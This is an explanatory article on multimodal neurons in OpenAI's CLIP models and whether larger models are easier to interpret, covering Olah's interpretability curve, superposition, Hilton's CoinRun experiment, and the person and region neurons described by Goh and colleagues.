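# Multimodal neurons in CLIP as a test of whether larger models are more interpretable

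## CLIP, its neurons and the tools for reading them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI introduced in January 2021. The networks learn to match images with their captions and can then sort pictures into categories that a user writes in plain English. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that single neurons on CLIP's image side respond to one subject across very different kinds of picture. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. The team called these multimodal neurons, a term borrowed from neuroscience.

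The report interested people who work on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. Some of them expected stronger models to form clearer concepts and so become easier to read. Chris Olah, one of the study's co-authors, had drawn this prediction as a curve. CLIP seemed to fit the prediction, but it only does if its neurons respond to abstract subjects, a person can reliably say what those subjects are, and the model's scale (its number of parameters, or the amount of data behind it) is the cause. A neuron might be abstract and still hard to read, and one that is both abstract and easy to read might be so because CLIP was trained on captions, not because of its scale.

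### How CLIP learns from captions

Older image classifiers learn from pictures that people have sorted into a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, the usual training set, has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million labelled images. Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, dropped the fixed list and collected about 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Web captions cover politicians, cities, brands and moods, most of which a list of object categories leaves out.

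CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP rescales both vectors to length one, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

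Training uses a contrastive loss, a score that falls when each picture matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and let $t$ be a positive multiplier that CLIP learns along with everything else. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{t s_{ij}}}\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{t s_{ji}}}\right]$$

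The left-hand sum takes each image and asks for the right caption. The right-hand sum takes each caption and asks for the right image. Here is a batch of three pairs with invented similarities:

| | "a dog" | "a car" | "a boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Car photo | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Boat photo | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With $t = 10$, the dog photo's row becomes 3, 1, 0, and its exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. The right caption therefore gets 20.1 / 23.8, or 84% of the probability, and contributes $-\log 0.84 = 0.17$ to the loss. The right caption gets 58% for the car photo (contributing 0.55) and 71% for the boat photo (0.35), so the image-to-caption half averages 0.36. In the columns, the right photo gets 84% for both the dog and boat captions. It gets only 42% for the car caption, which fits the boat photo exactly as well as the car photo, and this contributes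 0.86. The caption-to-image half averages 0.40, and the whole loss is 0.38. Giving all three options equal probability would produce a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10.

Most of the remaining loss comes from confusing car and boat, so the next adjustment to the encoders will mainly push those two apart. In the real training run, each batch held 32,768 pairs. In a batch that large, "a man at a microphone" will fit dozens of pictures, so the encoders can lower the loss by using any detail that helps match a picture to its caption, including who the man is and what the sign behind him says.

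### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category, typically "a photo of a" followed by the label, and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. CLIP compares the picture with every sentence and converts the similarities to probabilities with the same exponential formula as in training. According to the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

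In the released models the multiplier is 100, so small differences in similarity become large differences in percentage. In one example on the code page, the choices are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and a picture of a diagram scores 99.3% for "a diagram" and 0.4% for "a dog". Those figures imply a gap in cosine similarity of about 0.055. The percentages also depend on the list of labels, because they add up to 100 whatever the user has written. If the right label is missing, a wrong one still ranks first, perhaps with a high percentage.

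Researchers who have labelled images can instead use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the image encoder's output without changing the encoder.

### The 2021 models

Radford and colleagues trained five ResNet image encoders, which build up a description of a picture through many convolutional layers. They also trained three vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The number after the slash in a transformer's name is the patch width in pixels.

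Published parameter counts are scattered across several sources. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) lists totals for five of the eight models. *Unsupervised Domain Adaption Harnessing Vision-Language Pre-training* (2024) gives image-encoder counts for the two smallest ResNets, and *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) gives them for the transformers. The total for RN50x4 can be calculated from the size of its weights file, Hugging Face's *resnet50x4_clip.openai*, which is 714 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The totals for the two largest ResNets are rougher estimates from file sizes listed by the software company Jina AI. For these three models, subtracting the parameters of a text encoder of the right width gives the image-encoder count.

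| Model | Image-side parameters (millions) | Total parameters (millions) | Input width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 38.3 | 102.0 | 224 |
| RN101 | 56.3 | 119.7 | 224 |
| RN50x4 | about 87 | about 178 | 288 |
| RN50x16 | about 170 | about 290 | 384 |
| RN50x64 | about 420 | about 620 | 448 |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.8 | 151.3 | 224 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.2 | 149.6 | 224 |
| ViT-L/14 | 304.0 | 427.6 | 224 (also a 336 version) |

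Goh and colleagues concentrated on RN50x4, the middle ResNet by size, which has about as many image-side parameters as the two smaller transformers. The "x4" means that it uses roughly four times the computation of a ResNet-50, because the designers added layers and channels and enlarged the input images together. RN50x64 needs about 64 times the computation of RN50 but has only about six times the parameters. All eight models learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs, so comparing them can test the effect of parameters and computation but not of more data.

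Comparisons with models outside the family have a different problem, because the network changes along with the training data. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 has 38.3 million image-side parameters, compared with 23.5 million in the ImageNet version, partly because CLIP adds a final attention-pooling layer that weights and combines different parts of the picture.

At first, outside researchers could not check the whole range of CLIP models. OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 and RN101 alongside the neuron study in March 2021, but was still deciding whether to release the larger versions. It also published visualizations and example images for every neuron in RN50x4 in an online catalogue, OpenAI Microscope.

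### What a neuron is in a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across a grid of values. At each position, a filter multiplies the nearby values from the layer below by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant. A function called ReLU then usually replaces negative results with zero. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel. In research on interpreting image networks, "neuron" normally means a whole channel, which covers the same filter's responses at every position in the image.

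*DecomCAM* (2024) gives the dimensions of the final convolutional layer for three of the CLIP models. RN50 has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, RN50x4 has 2,560 on a 9 × 9 grid, and RN50x16 has 3,072 on a 12 × 12 grid. Each neuron in this layer of RN50x4 therefore produces 81 numbers per picture. Researchers reduce these to one activation, often the average or the maximum, and look for the kind of picture that makes it large. Because the wider models have more neurons, "most neurons are readable" refers to a different number of neurons in each model.

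### Two ways to read a neuron

The simpler method is to collect dataset examples. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network, records the neuron's activation for each, and looks at the images that scored highest. If they all show snow, the obvious guess is that the neuron responds to snow. Real pictures are easy to judge, but pictures of snow often also contain skis and pine trees, and the researcher can't tell from the top images alone which of these the neuron responds to. The method also can't reveal a response to a subject that is missing from the image set.

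The images that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead about its weaker activations. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the CLIP study, found that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activations, so the top images describe only the strongest ones. Cammarata also found that negative values, before ReLU removes them, often follow a pattern that a person can name, which the top images don't show either.

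Feature visualization makes an image instead of finding one. The network's weights stay fixed, and an optimizer changes the picture $x$ to solve

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \;\big[a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$, $R(x)$ is a penalty on noisy or unnatural pictures and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The optimizer starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the quantity in brackets, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. Because the procedure adds only what raises the score, skis should appear in the result only if skis themselves activate the neuron. That is the method's advantage over dataset examples.

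A feature visualization partly reflects the researcher's choice of the penalty $R$, but without a penalty the optimizer tends to settle on fine-grained patterns that look like static to a person. Each run also finds only one peak, so for a neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a written name, the optimizer may produce the face every time or blend all three into something no one can identify. Goh and colleagues struggled to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models and could not say why. A murky picture from a larger model might therefore mean that the neuron is less readable, or only that the optimizer needs different settings.

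Either method gives the researcher a hypothesis about what a neuron responds to. The neuron is interpretable in a useful sense only if a person can state that hypothesis and use it to predict the neuron's response to pictures that weren't used to form it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Both methods fail on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and so have no single subject to find. CLIP's spider neuron responds to photographs, lettering and cartoons, but it does not count as polysemantic because a person can see what they have in common. Whether things are related is partly a matter of judgement, and someone who accepts looser connections will find fewer polysemantic neurons.

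One explanation for these neurons is superposition: a network may store more features than a layer has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in very small networks. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the toy model squeezes a list of features $f$ into a smaller vector $x$ and then tries to recover it:

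$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$$

Suppose there are three features, snake, trumpet and lighthouse, and only two neurons. The features have the directions (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and $b$ is zero.

| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered snake, trumpet, lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1, 0, 0 |
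| Trumpet | −1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Lighthouse | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Snake and lighthouse | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two neurons can represent three features perfectly if only one feature appears at a time. Each feature interferes with the other two by −0.5, and ReLU sets those negative values to zero. If two features appear at once, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three appear, they cancel to zero. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that most pictures contain few of them. According to the analysis in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), features can all be at right angles as long as they don't outnumber the network's dimensions, but beyond that some must overlap.

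Taken alone, neuron 1 gives 0.5 for a snake and 0.5 for a lighthouse, so its dataset examples would be a mix of snakes and lighthouses, and a researcher would call it polysemantic. Yet the network keeps the two perfectly distinct, as anyone who measured activity along the snake direction, using both neurons, would see.

It is less certain how far real networks work this way. Elhage and colleagues noted that real layers, like their toy networks, often mix cleanly readable neurons with polysemantic ones. They thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks too, but they were much less sure about the tidy geometry, so there is little reason to expect this triangle in CLIP. If the general idea holds, a count of readable neurons can understate how orderly a model's concepts are. Researchers have since built tools such as sparse autoencoders to search for the directions themselves.

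## The prediction that stronger models form clearer concepts

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team, expected that over a wide range of models, networks would get easier to read as they got more capable. If they got harder to read instead, checking AI systems by reading their neurons would fail on the systems that most need checking. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described Olah's expectation in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he wrote after many conversations with Olah. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation, but Olah replied underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description".

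### Olah's curve

Olah's curve plots how easily a person can understand a model against how strong the model is. It falls, rises and then falls again. The weakest models, such as linear regression, are at the far left. Linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so a person can see which inputs matter by looking at the coefficients.

Somewhat stronger models have much messier concepts. Olah attributes this to their limited capacity, which keeps them from expressing the concepts their task requires, so they use rough substitutes. For example, a small network might perform better with a neuron for car wheels but be unable to form one. It might instead form a neuron that responds to dark circles low in the picture, which would also respond to frying pans and black dinner plates. Researchers later called this dip in interpretability the valley of confused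 abstractions.

Even stronger models can express the real concept, so interpretability rises. Olah expected it to keep rising until models perform about as well as people, and then to fall because stronger models would form concepts that are still crisp but that people don't have.

A better model becomes easier to interpret only if the concepts that help it are ones people already use. This is plausible for recognizing dogs but less so for tasks people do badly. A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go far better than any person, would be on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but hoped that people could understand its concepts with effort. Where the curve slopes down, Olah expected models to use useful ideas that take people more and more work to learn. Olah had already learned from ImageNet classifiers which features distinguish dog breeds.

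Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also guessed that AI systems would become more interpretable as they took up human concepts. Shah said this in an interview given before learning of Olah's views, and later summarized it in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. Shah expected the downturn in interpretability to come later than Olah did, and thought that even systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts that people can understand.

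If either version is right, people could inspect AI systems at least until the systems reach roughly human ability. Hubinger thought the final decline might not happen if the person interpreting the network had help from AI.

### The models behind the curve

The example in Hubinger's post compares two image classifiers, AlexNet from 2012 and InceptionV1 from 2014. InceptionV1 is much more accurate, and Olah found its concepts easier to read. But it has only about 7 million parameters, compared with about 60 million in AlexNet, and both were trained on ImageNet. Its advantage comes from a better design. The example fits the curve if "stronger" means more accurate, but it doesn't support the idea that more parameters or more data make a network readable.

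Olah later gave a longer list, starting with models that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, appears in the middle.

| Model | Olah's impression |
|---|---|
| MNIST model with no hidden layer | Easy to understand |
| MNIST model with one hidden layer | Very hard to understand |
| Large convolutional MNIST or CIFAR models | Perhaps slightly easier, with some readable filters |
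| AlexNet | Noticeably easier, with quite a few readable neurons |
| InceptionV1 | Noticeably easier still |

The list matches the curve's first fall and the climb after it, but its later models also differ from the earlier ones in depth, design and training data. Olah described the impressions as neither rigorous nor systematic. They came from one expert looking at neurons, whereas other researchers later ran scored tests with volunteers across vision models.

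Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, did not find the evidence from image classifiers strong. Filan wrote that the classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident without knowing how the network constructs them. Filan also pointed out that a system's concepts can be easy to understand but very hard to recover from its parts. People understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists still can't identify them from the wiring of a brain. So even if the curve correctly describes how clear a model's concepts are, it may not describe how easily a researcher can find them.

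### The 2021 interview

Olah returned to the idea in a podcast interview published in August 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how anyone could hope to understand very large models neuron by neuron. Olah's method was to work out circuits, groups of connected neurons that together compute something a person can describe. The largest carefully understood circuit had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. In the funder Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals that year, Olah named this gap as the approach's main weakness. Even in InceptionV1, by far the best-understood network, researchers had reverse engineered only about 30% of the neurons.

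Olah told Wiblin that simply scaling up the work was more plausible than people thought, though not the most promising approach. One reason was that features and circuits often become "crisper and easier to understand" in larger networks. Another was that circuits repeat. For example, the curve detectors in one family were rotated copies of one another, which made the circuit about 50 times simpler to describe.

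Wiblin asked whether weak models are confusing because they have too few parameters and must cram several concepts into the same place. Olah thought that was probably part of it, and connected it to polysemantic neurons. But weak models might also lack the computing capacity to form the right concept at all. In that case, a better interpretability tool couldn't recover the concept, though it could separate concepts that had been crammed together.

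Olah had discussed CLIP at length in the same interview, describing its late neurons as "incredibly abstract" and unlike the more concrete object detectors in earlier models. But Olah cited a paper led by Jacob Hilton, not CLIP, as evidence that stronger models are easier to interpret, calling the paper "maybe the most rigorous result pointing in this direction".

### Hilton's experiment on varied training data

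*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) studies a small convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. Its co-authors include Olah and Gabriel Goh, the CLIP study's lead author. The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its weights to earn more reward, which it received for collecting coins. It looks at one frame at a time, chooses a move and estimates its chance of success.

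CoinRun builds its levels at random, so the researchers could control how many different levels a network trained on. They chose seven numbers of levels between 100 and 100,000 and trained two networks for each, keeping the network size the same throughout.

They took eight features from the third of each network's five convolutional layers. A feature was a direction in the layer's activations, usually close to a single neuron. Two researchers scored the features without being told the number of levels. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense. Background scenery, for example, should have no effect. The table gives averages over the two networks, and the scores are also averaged over the two researchers.

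| Practice levels | Success on practice levels | Success on new levels | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 99.84% | 67% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 99.69% | 74% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 99.56% | 90% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 99.43% | 97% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99.53% | 99% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
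| 100,000 | 99.47% | 99% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

All the networks almost always beat the levels they were trained on. Those trained on few levels did much worse on new levels, and their features were mostly uninterpretable. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasts, using irrelevant background objects as cues. Most of the gain in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels.

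The scores are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Hilton and colleagues admitted that the researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly the network's estimate of success changed, and that they stopped scoring once the trend looked clear. They called the results "primarily illustrative". Even so, the lowest score at 30,000 levels is well above the highest at 100, and these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

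The researchers also checked their labels on their main CoinRun network. When they edited the weights to remove the feature labelled as a buzzsaw detector, the network lost 12.8% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.4%, and its other failures barely changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, it lost 32% of levels to them, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

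Based on these results, the team proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. When the data vary too little, a network can memorize them instead of learning features that also work on new cases. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. The interpretable features were in the layer that detects objects. Earlier layers seemed mostly to hold memorized colour patterns, and later layers held mixtures of objects that the team could not interpret.

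Hilton and colleagues considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) provides related evidence from language models. It kept the settings of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, but varied the training data, and reported that more diverse data led the model to form mechanisms for handling abstract symbols. The experiment tested these mechanisms by intervening on the model, so it is more relevant to abstraction than to how easily people can interpret the resulting model.

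Olah's best evidence in 2021 therefore concerned the variety of the data, with network size held fixed. Hilton and colleagues listed as an open question whether large enough models might develop interpretable features even without diverse data. Their hypothesis about data diversity also gives a different reason to expect readable neurons in CLIP, since a network no larger than an ordinary classifier might learn clear concepts from varied web captions.

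### Olah's doubts and the rival explanations

In December 2022, the LessWrong forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* asked whether the curve holds for language models. Olah later replied that "people shouldn't take this graph too seriously". He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to convey an intuition that was vague even then. He still thought that models sometimes get harder to understand and then easier, but he no longer saw a lack of capacity as the only likely cause.

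Overfitting is one alternative explanation. A network that has memorized its training examples tends to be harder to interpret, as in CoinRun, and ImageNet is harder to memorize than MNIST. If so, AlexNet is easier to interpret than a small digit classifier because of its training data, and making the digit classifier bigger might not help.

Superposition could also produce the pattern. If stronger models overlap their features less, more of their neurons will respond to a single subject, even if their concepts are no better than a weak model's. Olah noted that networks with more neurons sometimes store fewer features in superposition, so a larger model could be easier to interpret because it has more neurons to represent its features.

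The two effects may reinforce each other. A feature that responds to one memorized picture is almost never active, which makes it well suited to superposition. An overfitted network could therefore be full of simple features that look incoherent when a researcher examines one neuron at a time. A lack of capacity might have a similar effect if weak models' makeshift concepts also end up in superposition.

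Finally, the pattern might be peculiar to vision models, or only to the ones Olah studied. Olah suspected that several of these causes together produced it. For language models, Olah thought superposition was the main cause, because their features seem to be much sparser than those of vision models.

### Nanda's objection from small transformers

The LessWrong post began with an objection from Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, who doubted that the valley exists in language models. Tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but one-layer transformers, the smallest version of the design behind modern language models, turned out to be fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large transformers.

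The post's author replied that this could still fit the curve. One-layer transformers might be on the far left with linear regression, and the large models of 2022 might still be in the valley. Nanda thought it more likely that image networks and language transformers follow different curves.

The author's reply may be right, but it also shows how easily the curve can accommodate awkward results. Its horizontal axis has no units, so a bigger model can be placed in the valley if it is harder to read and past the valley if it is easier. The curve makes a definite prediction only if someone says in advance where the models being compared should fall. Olah had more or less done this for image classifiers by placing AlexNet and InceptionV1 on the upward slope, so a stronger model such as CLIP should be higher up.

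Another commenter suggested that language and image models might differ because text arrives as separate symbols, which may suit tidy, logical procedures, while an image network has to use many of its parameters to turn raw pixels into anything meaningful. Much of the confusion might arise in that step. If so, results from language models can neither support nor refute the curve for CLIP's image side.

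### What the prediction implies for CLIP

If the upward slope continues past InceptionV1, people should be able to understand a larger share of CLIP's neurons than of an older classifier's. The share matters more than the count because a wider layer can contain more interpretable neurons and also more uninterpretable ones. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the curve might still hold if its vertical axis showed the total amount of a model's ability that people understand. That total can rise even as people understand a smaller fraction of the model, which would be a much weaker reason for optimism.

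CLIP should also have fewer polysemantic neurons. This is hard to check because a neuron that responds to one abstract concept can look like one that responds to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical weak language model that treats "cheese" and "fromage" as unrelated and a stronger one that has a single concept for both. A neuron for that concept would respond to two words that share almost no letter patterns, and someone who didn't know French would call it polysemantic. CLIP's multimodal neurons pose the same problem on a larger scale.

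CLIP could pass both of these tests because its training data are far more varied than ImageNet, rather than because it is a stronger model. Comparing CLIP models with each other avoids this problem because they share the same training data. Readability should improve from RN50 through RN50x4 to RN50x64 if greater strength makes concepts clearer, but should be about the same in all three if the variety of the data matters instead.

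If readability improved with size, that would not show why size helps. The larger ResNets have more capacity to form concepts, but they also have wider layers, so they may need less superposition. If readability stayed flat or fell as the models grew, that would be evidence against both explanations.

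## What single neurons in CLIP respond to

Goh and colleagues looked for the pictures that activated each neuron in a trained CLIP model and described the patterns. They did not retrain the model on other data or with other settings. The study is therefore good evidence on whether CLIP's neurons are abstract, some evidence on how readable they are, and weak evidence on what made them that way. Most of it concerns the 2,560 neurons in the final convolutional layer of RN50x4, although the team found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size.

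### How the team examined a neuron

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron by looking through dataset examples. Photographs from the web often contain writing, so a picture of a spider might activate a neuron strongly because of the animal or because of a label beside it. The team could tell these apart by drawing English words as plain images, running them through the image encoder and listing the words that activated each neuron most. The image encoder receives only pixels, so a neuron that responds to a picture of the word "spider" is responding to the shapes of the letters.

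Ordinary feature visualization copes badly with neurons that respond to such different kinds of picture. The team therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the optimizer towards a chosen theme such as faces, logos, buildings or lettering. A researcher collects pictures of the theme and trains a linear probe to tell them from ordinary pictures, using the activations of an earlier layer. The optimizer then looks for the picture $x$ that maximizes

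$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

minus the usual penalty on unnatural pictures. Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the earlier layer and $f$ is the rest of the computation, so $f(g(x))$ is the neuron's own activation. The vector $w$ holds the probe's weights. The gradient $\nabla f(g(x))$ gives, for each activation in the earlier layer, how fast the neuron's activation would rise if that one rose slightly. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

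A simpler objective, $f(g(x)) + w^{T}g(x)$, would reward anything that looks like a face, whether or not it affects the neuron. Suppose the earlier layer has one neuron for mask-like eyes and one for smiling mouths, the face probe gives each a weight of 1, and the Spider-Man neuron's gradient is 2 for the eyes and 0 for the mouth. Drawing a smile that raises the mouth activation by 1 would add 1 to the simpler objective's second term and nothing to the faceted one. Raising the eye activation by 1 would add 2 to the faceted objective's second term, so the optimizer draws a masked face instead of a generic smiling one. Goh and colleagues found that the version with the gradient produced far better pictures.

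The researcher chooses the theme, so a face in the finished picture is only weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces. Researchers have to confirm that response with dataset examples.

All these methods look for the strongest responses, but for a few neurons the team also studied the whole range of activation. They divided the range, from the most negative value to the most positive, into equal intervals and took a fixed number of images from each. They had to run millions of images through the model to fill the extreme intervals. A person then sorted the sampled images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata made the charts of the results and labelled more than 1,500 images for them.

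Hiding the activations keeps the labeller from seeing a connection to Donald Trump in a picture just because it strongly activated a supposed Trump neuron. Some bias remains, because the labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind.

Another limitation of the charts is that they show what share of the images at a given activation are about Trump, but not what share of all Trump images activate the neuron. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows Trump and the neuron misses half of those images. The missed images would lie near zero activation, among an enormous number of unrelated ones. A sample of 50 images from that interval would almost certainly include no pictures of Trump, so the chart would not reveal the misses. Goh and colleagues pointed this out, and for the Trump neuron they also started from the images, collecting pictures of particular people and measuring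 the neuron's response to each.

### The families of neurons

The team sorted a selection of neurons from four CLIP models into families by hand, choosing labels after looking at hundreds of images for each neuron. Besides people and regions, the families include these:

| Family | What its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Colour | For example, yellow things and pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
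| Emotion | For example, smiles and the word "joy" |
| Religion | The symbols, buildings and texts of one religion |
| Art style | A way of drawing, rendering or photographing a picture |
| Time | Signs of a season, a day, a year or a whole era |
| Counting | A certain number of copies of the same person or thing |
| Image feature | Objects, but also watermarks |
| Typographic | Strings of letters such as "-ing" |

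The neurons in these families vary in how abstract they are. A surprise neuron responds to both mostly hidden faces and pictures of "OMG!", which have nothing visual in common. A "positivity" neuron responds to thanks in English, French, German and Spanish, and even to the Indonesian word for congratulations, although OpenAI had filtered the training captions to be in English. The "-ing" neuron detects spelling. It responds to rotated text and different font sizes, but responds more weakly to text that needs more letter changes to become "-ing".

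CLIP also appears to read only the Latin alphabet. Chinese or Arabic writing activates the neuron for the matching region, but Goh and colleagues found no case where a word in a non-Latin script activated a neuron for the word's meaning.

The families show the variety of neurons in CLIP, but they can't establish how common such neurons are, because the team picked the examples.

### Person neurons

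InceptionV1 also has a neuron for people. Goh and colleagues set it beside the Spider-Man neuron to show what had changed.

| Kind of picture | InceptionV1, neuron 483 | CLIP RN50x4, neuron 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | People's faces in general | Spiders and people in Spider-Man costumes |
| Drawings | No significant response to drawn faces | Spider-Man comics and spider icons |
| Written words | No significant response | "Spider" and some other words |

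The older neuron responds to one kind of object in one kind of picture, while the CLIP neuron responds to a subject, including heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. This striking contrast involves only one hand-picked neuron from each network, and Goh and colleagues acknowledged that earlier models might contain multimodal neurons that nobody has found.

The team also found a neuron for Jesus Christ, which responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings and the written name. Another, for Adolf Hitler, responds to his face, Nazi symbols and historical documents, and also to German food.

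Donald Trump is the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model, and they studied the one in RN50x4 most closely. It responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The team labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero, and above 30 standard deviations more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. (If activations followed a bell curve, a value that high would never occur. The strong activations of CLIP's neurons are much more common than a bell curve allows.)

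To test the Trump neuron on other people, Goh and colleagues searched the web for pictures of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone and removed any without a clear view of the face. They kept the setting the same because a neuron that responded to microphones or podiums could otherwise be mistaken for one that responds to politicians. Mike Pence, Trump's first vice-president, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser, activated the neuron more weakly than Trump did. In general, the strength of the response roughly matched how closely people would informally associate each figure with Trump. Goh and colleagues compared the neuron to a landscape of associations in which Trump is the highest peak.

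The neuron's most negative responses were to musicians such as Eminem and Nicki Minaj, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. The labelled set contained only four images about black or gay rights, too few to rely on, so the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without first looking at their activations. These images produced responses of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of King, produced responses of −4 or lower, while an image of several black teenagers raising their fists produced only −2.5.

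ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so differences among negative values don't reach the rest of the network. A rainbow flag therefore has the same effect through this neuron as a picture that produces a value only slightly below zero.

Most of the people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own, so a list of its person neurons is a poor guide to whom it can identify. The model represents the others through combinations of neurons, often related ones. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Pence. Which people get a neuron seems to depend on chance, how often they appear in the training data and how strongly others react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues suspected that data from 2016 would have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton too.

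### Region neurons

Region neurons respond to the names of a region's countries and cities, its architecture, public figures, clothing and wildlife, the faces of its most common ethnic group, and its script if that isn't the Roman alphabet. Many also respond to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map, most strongly near distinctive coastlines such as the Gulf of Carpentaria in Australia. The regions range in size from the West Coast of the United States to the Northern Hemisphere, whose neuron responds to moose, bears, coniferous forest and the top third of a world map.

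A neuron for a large region often doesn't respond when a neuron for a smaller region fits better. The general United States neuron mostly doesn't respond to the names of American cities, which have neurons such as the West Coast one, whereas the Europe neuron does respond to European cities. Every model the team examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no United Kingdom neuron, and in those models the Europe neuron seems to cover the United Kingdom. Australia is both a country and a continent, so there may be no convenient larger region to group it under.

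The number of region neurons depends heavily on the definition. The team listed place names, the adjectives and nouns for their inhabitants, and currencies, then checked the five written words that most activated each neuron. In RN50x4, all five words were on the list for 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer. This test misses a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey" and a German one that responds to "volkswagen". To allow for such cases, the team grouped the neurons by how many of their five words were geographic and estimated what share of each group were region neurons. A fairly conservative definition gave about 4%, and a looser one gave as much as 8%, or about 200 neurons.

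The looser definition includes neurons that have a place as a secondary subject. An entrepreneurship neuron responds to California on a map, and a neuron for cold responds to the Arctic. An angel neuron responds to "Los Angeles" and to California, presumably because of the city's name. A faint response to part of one map could be an accident, so Goh and colleagues recommended checking it against several maps and the names of countries and cities.

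The team studied one of RN50x4's three Africa neurons by labelling more than 400 images. Images that activated it strongly mostly showed flags, country names, maps, television networks and other national symbols. Images that activated it moderately mostly showed people of African descent. The team suggested that any photograph of a person gives weak evidence of where the photograph comes from, while flags are rare but give strong evidence.

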